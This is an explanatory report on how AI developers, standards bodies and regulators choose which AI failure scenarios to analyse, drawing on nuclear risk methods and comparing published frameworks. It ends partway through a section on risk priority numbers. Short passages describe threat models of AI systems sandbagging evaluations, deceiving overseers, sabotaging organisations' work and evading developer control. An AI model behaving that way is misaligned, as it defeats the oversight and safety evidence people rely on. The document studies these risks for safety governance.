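# Choosing Which Unlikely AI Failure Scenarios to Analyse

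## Why most failure scenarios go unanalysed

An AI failure scenario is a specific chain of events that leads from a first cause to a harm. For example, a criminal group uses an AI model to write convincing phishing messages, an engineer at an electricity company opens one, the company's defences miss the intrusion, and a region loses power. AI developers, evaluators and regulators use such scenarios to decide what to test, which safeguards to require and whether a model is fit for release. Writing a scenario down takes a few minutes, but analysing it can take specialists weeks, because they have to work out how each step would happen, how likely it is and how much damage would follow. Teams always have more scenarios than they have time to analyse, so they leave most of them unanalysed. Nuclear engineers have faced the same problem for half a century, and much of the vocabulary comes from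 them.

A *hazard* is a condition or source that can lead to harm. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean as an example. It is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. A model's ability to write phishing messages is also a hazard. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) objects to treating capability test scores as measures of risk, because a score is only one input to a risk estimate.

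A *pathway* is a route to harm that many similar scenarios share. For example, phishing can lead to a break-in and then a power cut, regardless of the attacker or the company. A *threat model* describes who or what could cause harm with an AI system, by what route, and how severe the harm could be. Touzet and colleagues reserve this term for cases where an adversary intends harm, but here it also covers cases where an AI system causes harm with no malicious person behind it.

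### Risk as a set of triplets

For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answer for any one scenario is a triplet, made up of the scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

They defined risk as a set of triplets, each giving a scenario, its probability and its damage, because a single number loses too much information. A 1 in 10 chance of a million dollars' damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance of ten billion both give $100,000 when probability is multiplied by damage, yet few people would consider the risks equal. Adding up these products over all scenarios gives the expected damage, which loses the same information. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the triplet, but Siu, Stutzke and colleagues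 (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, concede that many risk analysts and some of the NRC's own documents still use the product because it is easy to compare with a numerical safety goal.

Each *s* in the definition is a category of scenarios, so the definition does not settle what belongs on the list. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. An analyst can always divide a scenario into finer ones, so the number N depends on the chosen level of detail as much as on the plant.

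Critics of the Reactor Safety Study (1975), the first comprehensive risk study of nuclear plants, asked why anyone should trust a finite analysis when the real list of scenarios is infinite. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding one more category, number N + 1, for everything nobody has thought of. Its probability can be judged from evidence, like that of any other category. One piece of evidence always available is that nothing in this category has happened yet, or it would already be on the list by name. This is more reassuring the longer people have been watching.

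### How quickly scenarios multiply

To see the scale of the problem, suppose a team wants to cover deliberate and accidental harms from one AI model and describes each scenario by five features.

| Feature | Options | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Actor (criminal gang, state agency, terrorist group, careless employee, the AI system itself) | 5 | 5 |
| Capability of the model that the scenario depends on | 10 | 50 |
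| Target | 20 | 1,000 |
| Which of five safeguards fail (at least one) | 31 | 31,000 |
| Order of four intermediate events | 24 | 744,000 |

Most of these combinations are absurd or too similar to others to analyse separately. Suppose an analyst could reject 99 in every 100 after looking at each for ten seconds. The sorting would take a full working year and leave 7,440 scenarios. A team that finished one analysis every two weeks would need 286 years to get through them. Adding a sixth safeguard would make the system safer but roughly double the number of combinations, because there would then be 63 ways for at least one safeguard to fail.

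Hiring more people would not close a gap this large. Ten teams would still need almost three decades, and the model would be out of use long before they finished.

### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers use two kinds of diagram to organise the many possible failure scenarios. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) explains both by starting from the plan, the course of events in which everything goes right. Every failure scenario departs from the plan at some point and reaches an end state. An event tree shows the branches going out from a point of departure, and a fault tree shows the branches leading to an end state.

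An event tree starts from an initiating event, the first disturbance in an accident sequence, and splits wherever a later step could go one way or the other. Touzet and colleagues sketch one for AI that starts with the public release, without sufficient safeguards, of a model that can devise highly convincing phishing schemes. The tree then splits on whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The following probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have already gone badly: 0.5 that attackers adapt the model, 0.2 that the defences miss the attack, and 0.05 that it compromises the grid. The tree has four endings: nobody adapts the model (0.5); the defences catch the attack (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4); the attack gets through but causes only minor disruption (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95 =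 0.095); or the grid fails (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005).

A fault tree breaks a failure down into the events that would have to happen for it to occur. Suppose the defences in the example above miss the attack only if the mail filter passes the message AND the staff fail to stop it. The staff fail if nobody reports the message OR the security desk ignores the report. AND and OR are the gates of the tree. If the filter passes half of such messages, one in five of those goes unreported, and the desk ignores a quarter of the reports it gets, the chance of a miss is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.2, the figure given above. The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event at the top. There are two here. In one, the filter passes the message and nobody reports it. In the other, the filter passes the message and the desk ignores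 the report. The filter fails in both, so it is the first thing to look at.

That calculation assumes that the filter and the staff fail independently, but a message good enough to fool the filter may well fool the staff too. If the staff miss 80 per cent of the messages that pass the filter, the chance of a message getting past both rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of grid failure doubles. For this reason, the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) singles out problems that can disable more than one component at once.

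Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines event trees and fault trees. Analysts list the initiating events, estimate how often each occurs, and draw an event tree for each, using fault trees to calculate the probabilities at the branches. They then multiply the probability of each sequence by the frequency of its initiating event and add up the results for all sequences that lead to the same outcome. If developers released an under-protected phishing model twice a year, the tree above would give 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 grid failures a year, or one a century on average. A PRA for a real plant contains thousands of sequences and gives each frequency as a range.

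The method can change which scenarios people think are worth studying. Before the Reactor Safety Study, the prevailing view was that the main accident to worry about was the rupture of a large pipe. This accident was part of nuclear plants' design basis, the set of accidents that an owner must show the plant can withstand. Siu and colleagues recount that the study found some less severe accidents, such as the loss of coolant through a small break, could matter more to the overall risk. Someone who chose scenarios by how dramatic the first event looked would have missed these accidents.

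### Why AI makes the choice harder

Reactor analysts have a record of accidents to work from, though a small one. Siu and colleagues review several attempts to estimate the frequency of core damage from history alone. One count has eleven accidents in 14,400 reactor-years; a later one, which excludes doubtful cases, has six in 15,400. Even if every reactor were identical, six accidents would leave the true frequency anywhere between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,400 per reactor-year. Reactors also differ, so the NRC considers such figures too coarse to regulate by. It relies instead on PRA, which uses the more plentiful failure records of pumps, valves and other components that are similar from plant to plant.

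Catastrophic AI accidents have not happened, and there are few years of observation from which to estimate their frequency. With no prior view about its frequency, a type of accident that has never occurred in *n* years of operation has a 95 per cent chance of being rarer than about 3/*n* per year. For 15,000 reactor-years, that bound is 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year. For five years of experience with some kind of AI system, it is 0.6 per year, which rules out almost nothing. Analysts cannot estimate the frequency from component data either. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an analyst can divide a power network into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but cannot divide a modern neural network into parts with their own failure rates. More data may exist where AI only makes an existing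 crime easier, though Touzet and colleagues warn that figures for the crime without AI are often missing as well.

The few records that exist also go out of date. A reactor remains recognisably the same machine for decades, even as the plant changes and its owners revise the PRA. Developers retrain and replace AI models within months, and each new version may have abilities that the last one lacked. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that, for a traditional risk assessor, modelling modern AI is like modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. A scenario that an analyst sensibly set aside may therefore deserve a full analysis a few months later.

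Attackers are a further difficulty because they look for a system's weakest point, which physical processes such as corrosion do not. Touzet and colleagues show that a model that treats each phishing attempt as an independent draw from the same distribution will underestimate the chance of a breach, because the attacker learns from failed attempts. Wisakanto and colleagues extend the concern to the AI system itself, which might find ways to satisfy its objective that its designers never anticipated. In both cases, the branches of the tree depend on how the attacker or the AI system responds to the safeguards in place.

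Some of the harms have no precedent, so analysts rely on expert judgement to assess them. People tend to judge an event likely when examples come easily to mind, so a much-discussed scenario can get more attention than a more probable one that is rarely discussed. Wisakanto and colleagues think current practice already has this problem, with selective testing of commonly cited hazards and undocumented assumptions about which risks to prioritise. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) doubt that event trees and fault trees alone would solve it, because AI catastrophes would involve economic, political and social interactions as well as component failures. They recommend a range of other techniques, including system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which analysts use to look for failures of control.

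Analysts can still use probability. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for what one would count in repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge, and they argue that probability is the right tool when data are scarce. Their argument is sound, and an analyst can therefore assign a probability to an unprecedented AI scenario. But an honest estimate will often be a range several orders of magnitude wide, and two scenarios with ranges that wide are hard to rank.

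### Listing, analysing and mitigating

Discussions of AI risk often fail to distinguish between three decisions: which scenarios to list, which to analyse and which to mitigate. Risk management standards broadly separate these decisions. Koessler and Schuett follow the international standard ISO 31000, in which risk assessment consists of identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, and its results then inform a decision about treatment. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes building detailed scenarios in identification, but it also keeps treatment separate.

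A list of failure scenarios should be broad, because adding an entry takes little work. Campos and colleagues would let a developer leave out a known risk only where scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and they want testers to search for unknown risks without a fixed set of categories. Choosing what to mitigate is also separate from choosing what to analyse. A developer can require two people to approve every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without having analysed any theft scenarios, and an analysis can find that nothing more needs doing.

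Analysts leave scenarios out for different reasons, and confusing those reasons leads to bad inferences. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, critics complained that probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) had not predicted it. Siu and colleagues answer that a PRA does not make predictions, and that a scenario's absence from one does not mean the analysts thought it impossible. They may have judged it unimportant to the decision at hand, or not known enough to include it. The same caution applies to an AI developer's safety documents. A long list of dangers is not evidence that anyone has analysed them, and a danger may be missing because the developer dismissed it, postponed it or overlooked it.

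OpenAI and Anthropic publish criteria for choosing which scenarios to analyse, but the research literature tends to give the choice only a sentence. Campos and colleagues tell developers to prioritise the most severe and probable harms from the full space of scenarios. Touzet and colleagues would spend limited resources on the scenarios likely to contribute most to the overall risk. Both recommendations are reasonable but circular, because the analysis is supposed to establish how severe and probable the harms are.

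Deciding which scenarios to analyse itself takes some analysis. Nuclear analysts reduce this problem by working in rounds. They first assess scenarios using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, then model realistically the ones that still look important. To start, they need a rough figure for each scenario. A plant's operating history can supply one for a pipe break, but for an AI model released last month, an analyst may have only a handful of test results and some experts who disagree.

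## The criteria AI developers and regulators publish

AI developers and regulators mostly publish rules for choosing categories of risk rather than individual scenarios. A developer picks a few *priority risks*, such as help with making biological weapons, and writes threat models and detailed scenarios for those. A scenario outside these risks is unlikely to get a full analysis, however harmful it might be.

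Developers explain these choices in frontier AI frameworks, which set out how a company handles the largest risks from its most advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines twelve of them and notes that new laws increasingly treat them as a way to hold companies to account. A framework usually sets a *capability threshold* for each priority risk, which is the level of AI ability at which the developer judges that the risk becomes real. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. The choice of priority risks therefore also determines what the developer tests its models for.

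### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most explicit rule. OpenAI groups risks by the AI capability behind them and gives its closest attention to three groups, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each one it maintains a threat model, measures the capability at every significant release and prepares safeguards. A capability qualifies if it creates a risk that passes five tests:

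1. *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* A plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
4. *Net new.* Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. OpenAI suggests the tools available in 2021 as the point of comparison.
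5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is a *severity floor*, the least harm a scenario must involve to be considered. OpenAI says it set the floor high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work addresses many smaller harms.

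In the first test, "plausible" means only that someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to the harm, though the word usually suggests a reasonable chance. A risk with a 1 in 10 million chance of happening this year can pass, just as one with a 1 in 10 chance can. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether the safeguards for a particular release are good enough. This lets it choose its priority risks without estimating probabilities, which is hard to do for AI. But the test excludes very little, because an imaginative analyst can find a pathway to most disasters, so OpenAI has to rely on the other four tests to narrow the list.

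A risk must pass all five tests, so even a capability that could kill millions of people fails if nobody knows how to measure it.

OpenAI does not publish a test-by-test scoring of its categories, but its description of biological capabilities covers most of the criteria. In the pathway it describes, a model gives a person with basic technical training the expertise they lack to carry out an attack with a known biological agent. To measure the capability, OpenAI tests models on five stages of the process, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and on whether they can work with relevant tools. The harm is severe enough, since OpenAI estimates that millions might die if more people could create new agents as dangerous as the worst known ones. The harm is net new if the model gives a novice meaningful help beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would give. The deaths would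 be irreversible, and OpenAI notes that society has few safeguards against an attack with a new agent of that kind.

The second answer is the least certain. A model can do well on questions about laboratory work without being able to guide a novice through it, so the test results are only indirect evidence of the danger. OpenAI partly accepts this and supplements its automated tests with slower studies, including trials in real laboratories.

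### What OpenAI moved or dropped

The framework's first version, in 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In version 2, OpenAI applied the five tests and rearranged the categories. It also created a second tier, Research Categories, for capabilities that fail a test but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI develops threat models and measurement methods for these capabilities and periodically reviews the findings, but it does not commit to measuring the capabilities at each release.

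| Category in the first version | Place in version 2 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Meets the tests |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Meets the tests |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research | Much of the necessary information is secret, and the physical barriers are high |
| Model autonomy: self-improvement | Tracked | A distinct risk that is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable |
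| Model autonomy: acting alone for long periods, and copying itself and adapting | Research | Threat models not mature enough |
| Persuasion | Neither | Does not fit the criteria; needs solutions at the level of society |

The nuclear decision shows how much the tests depend on what a developer can study. A nuclear weapon could clearly cause severe harm, but OpenAI moved the category partly because it cannot fully investigate nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That reason concerns OpenAI's access to information, whereas its other reason, that building a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, concerns the danger itself.

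Two of the Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, are new. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming in an evaluation, and undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting weaknesses in safety code. Neither has to cause mass casualties itself, but OpenAI studies them because they could invalidate the evidence that a model is safe in the tracked areas. The five tests don't include this reason for studying a risk.

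OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It now handles it through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion failed, but it refers to its definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, grave injuries and dollars. A campaign that destroyed public trust in elections might do great damage that can't be measured in any of these units, so the severity threshold can exclude a harm because of its kind as well as its size.

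Version 2 remained in use through 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity.

### How Anthropic weighs threat models

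Anthropic weighs several considerations together and has no pass-or-fail tests. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) analyses four threat models. In the first, AI models with access to powerful organisations sabotage those organisations' work. In the second, AI automates research so thoroughly that rapid progress upsets the balance of power or leads to catastrophe through AI systems with dangerous goals. In the third, individuals or small groups have known types of chemical or biological weapons, and in the fourth, better-resourced teams have new types.

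Anthropic studies so few risks because it expects concentrated effort to produce stronger safeguards and analyses, many of which will partly apply to other risks. It thinks analysing many more would leave its staff too little time for each. The argument is strongest when the risks are similar. A filter that detects requests about one kind of weapon may be easy to adapt to another, but a study of how someone might grow a pathogen will not help much with financial fraud.

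An appendix to the report gives the criteria. The first is that the potential damage is both high and likely. Anthropic connects this with expected damage, which it sometimes estimates roughly and otherwise judges informally.

Anthropic compares the expected harm from sabotage by AI models with that from a global catastrophe without using absolute numbers. If a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause damage *D*, its expected damage is *pD*. If sabotage made the catastrophe 50 per cent more likely, it would add 0.5*pD*. Anthropic concludes that the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that from the catastrophe, whatever *p* and *D* are.

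This holds only if the sabotage happens. If the probability of sabotage is *q*, the added expected damage is 0.5*qpD*, and with *q* at 1 in 10 the ratio falls from a half to a twentieth. Anthropic discusses this likelihood separately and in words. It considers sabotage on this scale very unlikely if models cannot reliably carry out complex technical work and people review what they do, but highly plausible if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. In the second case, it says, the likelihood depends on the models' goals and on how closely people monitor them.

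The second criterion is that AI clearly adds risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions already create. It resembles OpenAI's "net new" test but has no reference year.

Third, Anthropic checks threat scenarios against history, giving lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or relatively harmless unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Small groups have very rarely carried out biological attacks with many victims, so the historical record alone would count against one of Anthropic's own priorities. The argument for keeping that priority is that would-be attackers have lacked expertise and AI could provide it.

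Anthropic also considers whether work on one threat model would help with others, and whether a threat would give early warning. It favours prevention where warning signs are hard to get or hard to act on in time. Sabotage scored well on the first consideration because Anthropic expects it to provide early experience of problems that will matter for other risks. The appendix gives no weights for the criteria, so two analysts could apply them and choose different threat models.

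The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires every Risk Report to state its selection criteria and to cover at least the threat models listed in the policy, which match the four in the February report. Later reports can add threat models, but Anthropic would have to amend the policy to drop any of these four.

Ease of assessment also has some influence. The policy's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research. It does so partly because this field is "more tractable to assess" and partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner.

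In its policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, but sets no general minimum number of deaths or dollar losses. For new chemical and biological weapons, the threshold is the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

A developer may select a threat model without thinking the present risk is high. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage as very low but not negligible. Its second Risk Report, in August 2026, raised the rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

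### Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum

Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. It doesn't quantify "severe".

In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. The new level applies to models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in additional expected harm on a severe scale. The two companies have similar products and similar concerns about severe harm, but they made opposite decisions about much the same capability.

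Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas so that the company can detect less extreme risks earlier. OpenAI uses a similar term, Tracked Categories, for the risks it takes most seriously.

Google DeepMind has published less about how it chooses the areas. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that the company identifies its critical levels through "ongoing analysis" but versions 2 and 3 of the framework leave out the details. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

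The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In June 2025 it described what the priority risks in its members' frameworks have in common. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), frameworks are especially valuable for risks with four features:

- *Heightened marginal risk.* The model creates more risk than existing tools such as search engines.
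- *Severity and scale.* The harm could affect many people severely or cost tens of billions of dollars.
- *Credibility.* A credible pathway leads to extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- *Velocity and irreversibility.* The effects could be instantaneous, or potentially irreversible once something triggers them.

These are close to OpenAI's tests but omit the requirement of measurability. They are similar because the companies read one another's documents. OpenAI says its criteria draw partly on Meta's framework, which starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards. The forum's financial figure is about a tenth of OpenAI's. For comparison, the forum cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

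On credibility, the Frontier Model Forum admits that developers have little evidence about how AI might lead to extreme harm. It advises them to allow for realistic advances in capability without becoming too speculative, but gives no rule for where speculation begins.

The forum also discusses the choice of baseline, which affects any test of novelty. A developer can compare its model with the world at a fixed date or with the world as it is now, including competitors' models. If several companies have already released models that help novices with a dangerous task, one more such model adds little risk compared with the present, and each company in turn can give the same excuse. The forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 baseline OpenAI uses, keeps the capability on the list, but the forum warns that it could disadvantage a developer that is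 more careful than its competitors.

### Compulsory risks and severity floors in law

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other systemic risks, starting from possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

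The Code counts a risk as systemic if it has three essential characteristics: it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that depend on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on the public. Six other characteristics are optional but strengthen the case: the risk grows with capability, grows with reach, develops quickly, triggers or worsens other harms, is hard or impossible to reverse, and could let a few actors cause disproportionate damage.

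California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with California's for its proposed rules on large AI developers.

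An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people would be well above California's floor and well below OpenAI's. The financial floors are further apart, by a factor of at least 200 if "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion or more. OpenAI now works with both sets of figures, since its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements, uses the lower ones.

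The new document also restores some of the risks OpenAI had removed, because they are on the EU's compulsory list. Nuclear and radiological threats are back as part of CBRN, and persuasion, which OpenAI's own criteria had excluded thirteen months earlier, is back as harmful manipulation. Despite the EU requirement, OpenAI analyses manipulation less fully than the other three risks. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for those three, but describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than tests before release.

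TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, grades risks rather than selecting a few. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) bases the grades on dimensions such as the setting in which people use an AI system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and matches countermeasures to each grade. An AI system that controls part of a power grid would presumably rank above one that writes advertisements, even if both ran on the same model.

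An assessor can establish these facts about a system without estimating the probability of an accident. The framework's list of risks is also far wider than any developer's set of priorities. It includes biased training data, unreliable robots, loss of human control, and effects on social structure, the environment and ethical norms. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the grading principles were introduced in version 2.0. The framework is not legally binding, but the law scholar Wen Yuheng expects regulators to judge companies against it (interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

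### How the rules treat slow, cumulative harm

The table compares the rules on five properties. "Novelty" means that AI must add something to the risk.

| Rule | Severity | Likelihood | Novelty | Measurability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No, only a causal pathway | Yes, compared with 2021 | Yes | Yes, unless the harm is immediate |
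| Anthropic, Risk Report | High damage, no figure | Yes | Yes | Not a listed criterion | Not directly, but lack of early warning counts |
| Flynn and colleagues, for Google DeepMind | Severe harm, no figure | Through expected harm, for manipulation | Through additional harm, for manipulation | None stated | None stated |
| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars | No, only a credible pathway | Yes | No | Yes, unless the harm is instantaneous |
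| EU Code of Practice, risks beyond the compulsory four | Significant impact, no figure | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects | Yes | No | Optional |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident | Foreseeable and material | Partly, through the exclusion of public information | No | No |
| TC260, grading principle | Through setting and scale of use | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

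An invented example shows how the rules differ in practice. Suppose 500 million people rely on AI assistants for health advice that is slightly worse than what they would otherwise have found, and 20,000 of them die early as a result over ten years.

This scenario falls outside California's definition because the deaths do not arise from a single incident, and that would be true even if there were 20 million of them. It also fails OpenAI's tests. The death toll is above the severity floor, but the harm is not immediate, and OpenAI could correct the model along the way. The harm would also be hard to measure before release, since the deaths depend on years of use. The Frontier Model Forum's fourth feature counts against the scenario for the same reason as OpenAI's fifth test, although the forum does not present its features as strict requirements.

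None of Anthropic's criteria excludes slow harm, but this example would rank low because 20,000 deaths over a decade would not destabilise global systems and Anthropic favours threats that give little warning. A slow harm that threatened to destabilise whole societies could rank higher. The EU Code treats speed and irreversibility as optional, so a developer could classify the scenario as a systemic risk. However, it is not one of the four compulsory risks, so someone would have to propose it. China's grading has no stated condition about speed, and 500 million users would count as a very large scale. Google DeepMind's announcement has no such condition either, but bad health advice would not count as manipulation.

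Developers have reasons for focusing their frameworks on sudden harms. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fast or irreversible harm may leave no time to respond, so a developer has to prepare in advance and may have to limit or stop a release. It adds that governments broadly agree about these extreme risks, whereas cultural differences can affect how people see other AI risks. A further reason comes from OpenAI, which believes that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions beyond a single company. Companies may still study subjects that their frameworks exclude. Anthropic, for instance, studies AI's effects on jobs and its encouragement of users' delusions in other research programmes.

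Critics reply that gradual harms can also end in catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive catastrophes, which come from an abrupt event, with accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken a society's institutions until a shock it could once have survived brings it down. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that as AI takes over work in the economy, culture and government, these institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. People might be unable to regain their influence afterwards, even if no single step looked like an accident.

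The developers' case is strongest for harms that people can see and correct in time. People would not see the harm in the health example. At the world's average death rate, about 4 million of the 500 million users would die each year anyway. An extra 2,000 deaths a year would raise that number by 0.05 per cent, far too little for anyone to notice in national statistics. A slow harm can therefore come with less warning than a sudden one, and analysts would have to look for it deliberately.

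Analysts can also miss gradual change within a priority risk. METR, which evaluates AI models, objects in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February argument leaves out the possibility that AI substantially speeds up AI research before it can automate all of it. A team that checks only whether a model can fully automate AI research could miss much of the danger that arises before then.

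A slow harm can still pass OpenAI's fifth test if nobody could remedy it. But finding out whether a slow harm is irremediable usually takes some analysis, and a risk that initially seems to fail the test may never get that analysis. Research Categories could solve this problem, because OpenAI created them for potentially severe risks that do not yet meet its criteria, but it did not include persuasion among them.

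## Ranking scenarios by severity and likelihood

The published criteria narrow the choice to a few categories of risk, but each category still contains far more scenarios than a team can analyse. A developer that prioritises cyberattacks must still decide whether to study a power cut, a bank theft or a compromised software update next. The obvious approach is to judge how severe and how likely each scenario is. The team can then calculate the expected damage, turn its judgements into scores, or rank scenarios by severity and consider likelihood later.

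### Expected damage

A scenario can have several possible outcomes, and its expected damage has to include all of them. Suppose a team thinks that if someone released a certain pathogen with an AI model's help, there would be a 90 per cent chance of 100 deaths, a 9 per cent chance of 10,000 and a 1 per cent chance of 10 million. The expected number of deaths from a release is 90 + 900 + 100,000 = 100,990. If the chance of a release is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected damage is about 101 deaths a year.

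Almost all of that total comes from the least likely outcome, for which the team has the least evidence. If a second analyst put the chance of 10 million deaths at 0.1 per cent and added the difference to the probability of the middle outcome, the total would fall to 11,080. The two analysts would agree almost completely about what would probably happen, but their totals would differ by a factor of nine.

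Analysts can sometimes avoid absolute numbers by comparing threats that lead to the same disaster, as Anthropic did when it put the expected harm from sabotage at about half that from a global catastrophe. The same method can rank several threats. One with a 1 in 10 chance of raising the probability of catastrophe by half adds 0.05 of the catastrophe's expected damage. A second, with a 9 in 10 chance of raising it by a tenth, adds 0.09, so it ranks higher although it sounds milder. Anthropic concentrates on versions of its sabotage threat that could cause a very large increase in that probability, such as 50 per cent or more. A team that used 50 per cent as a strict cutoff would leave out the second threat.

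The method fails when the threats lead to different disasters. To compare sabotage with a wave of AI-assisted fraud, a team would need the actual probability and severity of the catastrophe. It would also have to avoid counting deaths twice, since an estimate of the catastrophe's probability may already include the risk from sabotage.

### Risk priority numbers

Engineers who lack such figures often use scores. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways in which each part of a product or step of a process could fail, along with the causes and effects. The method dates from 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. One analysis can have hundreds of entries, so the team needs a rule for which to deal with first. The traditional rule is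 the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Each score runs from 1 to 10. A high detection score means existing checks would probably miss the failure. The team starts with the highest RPN and works down until it runs out of time or money.

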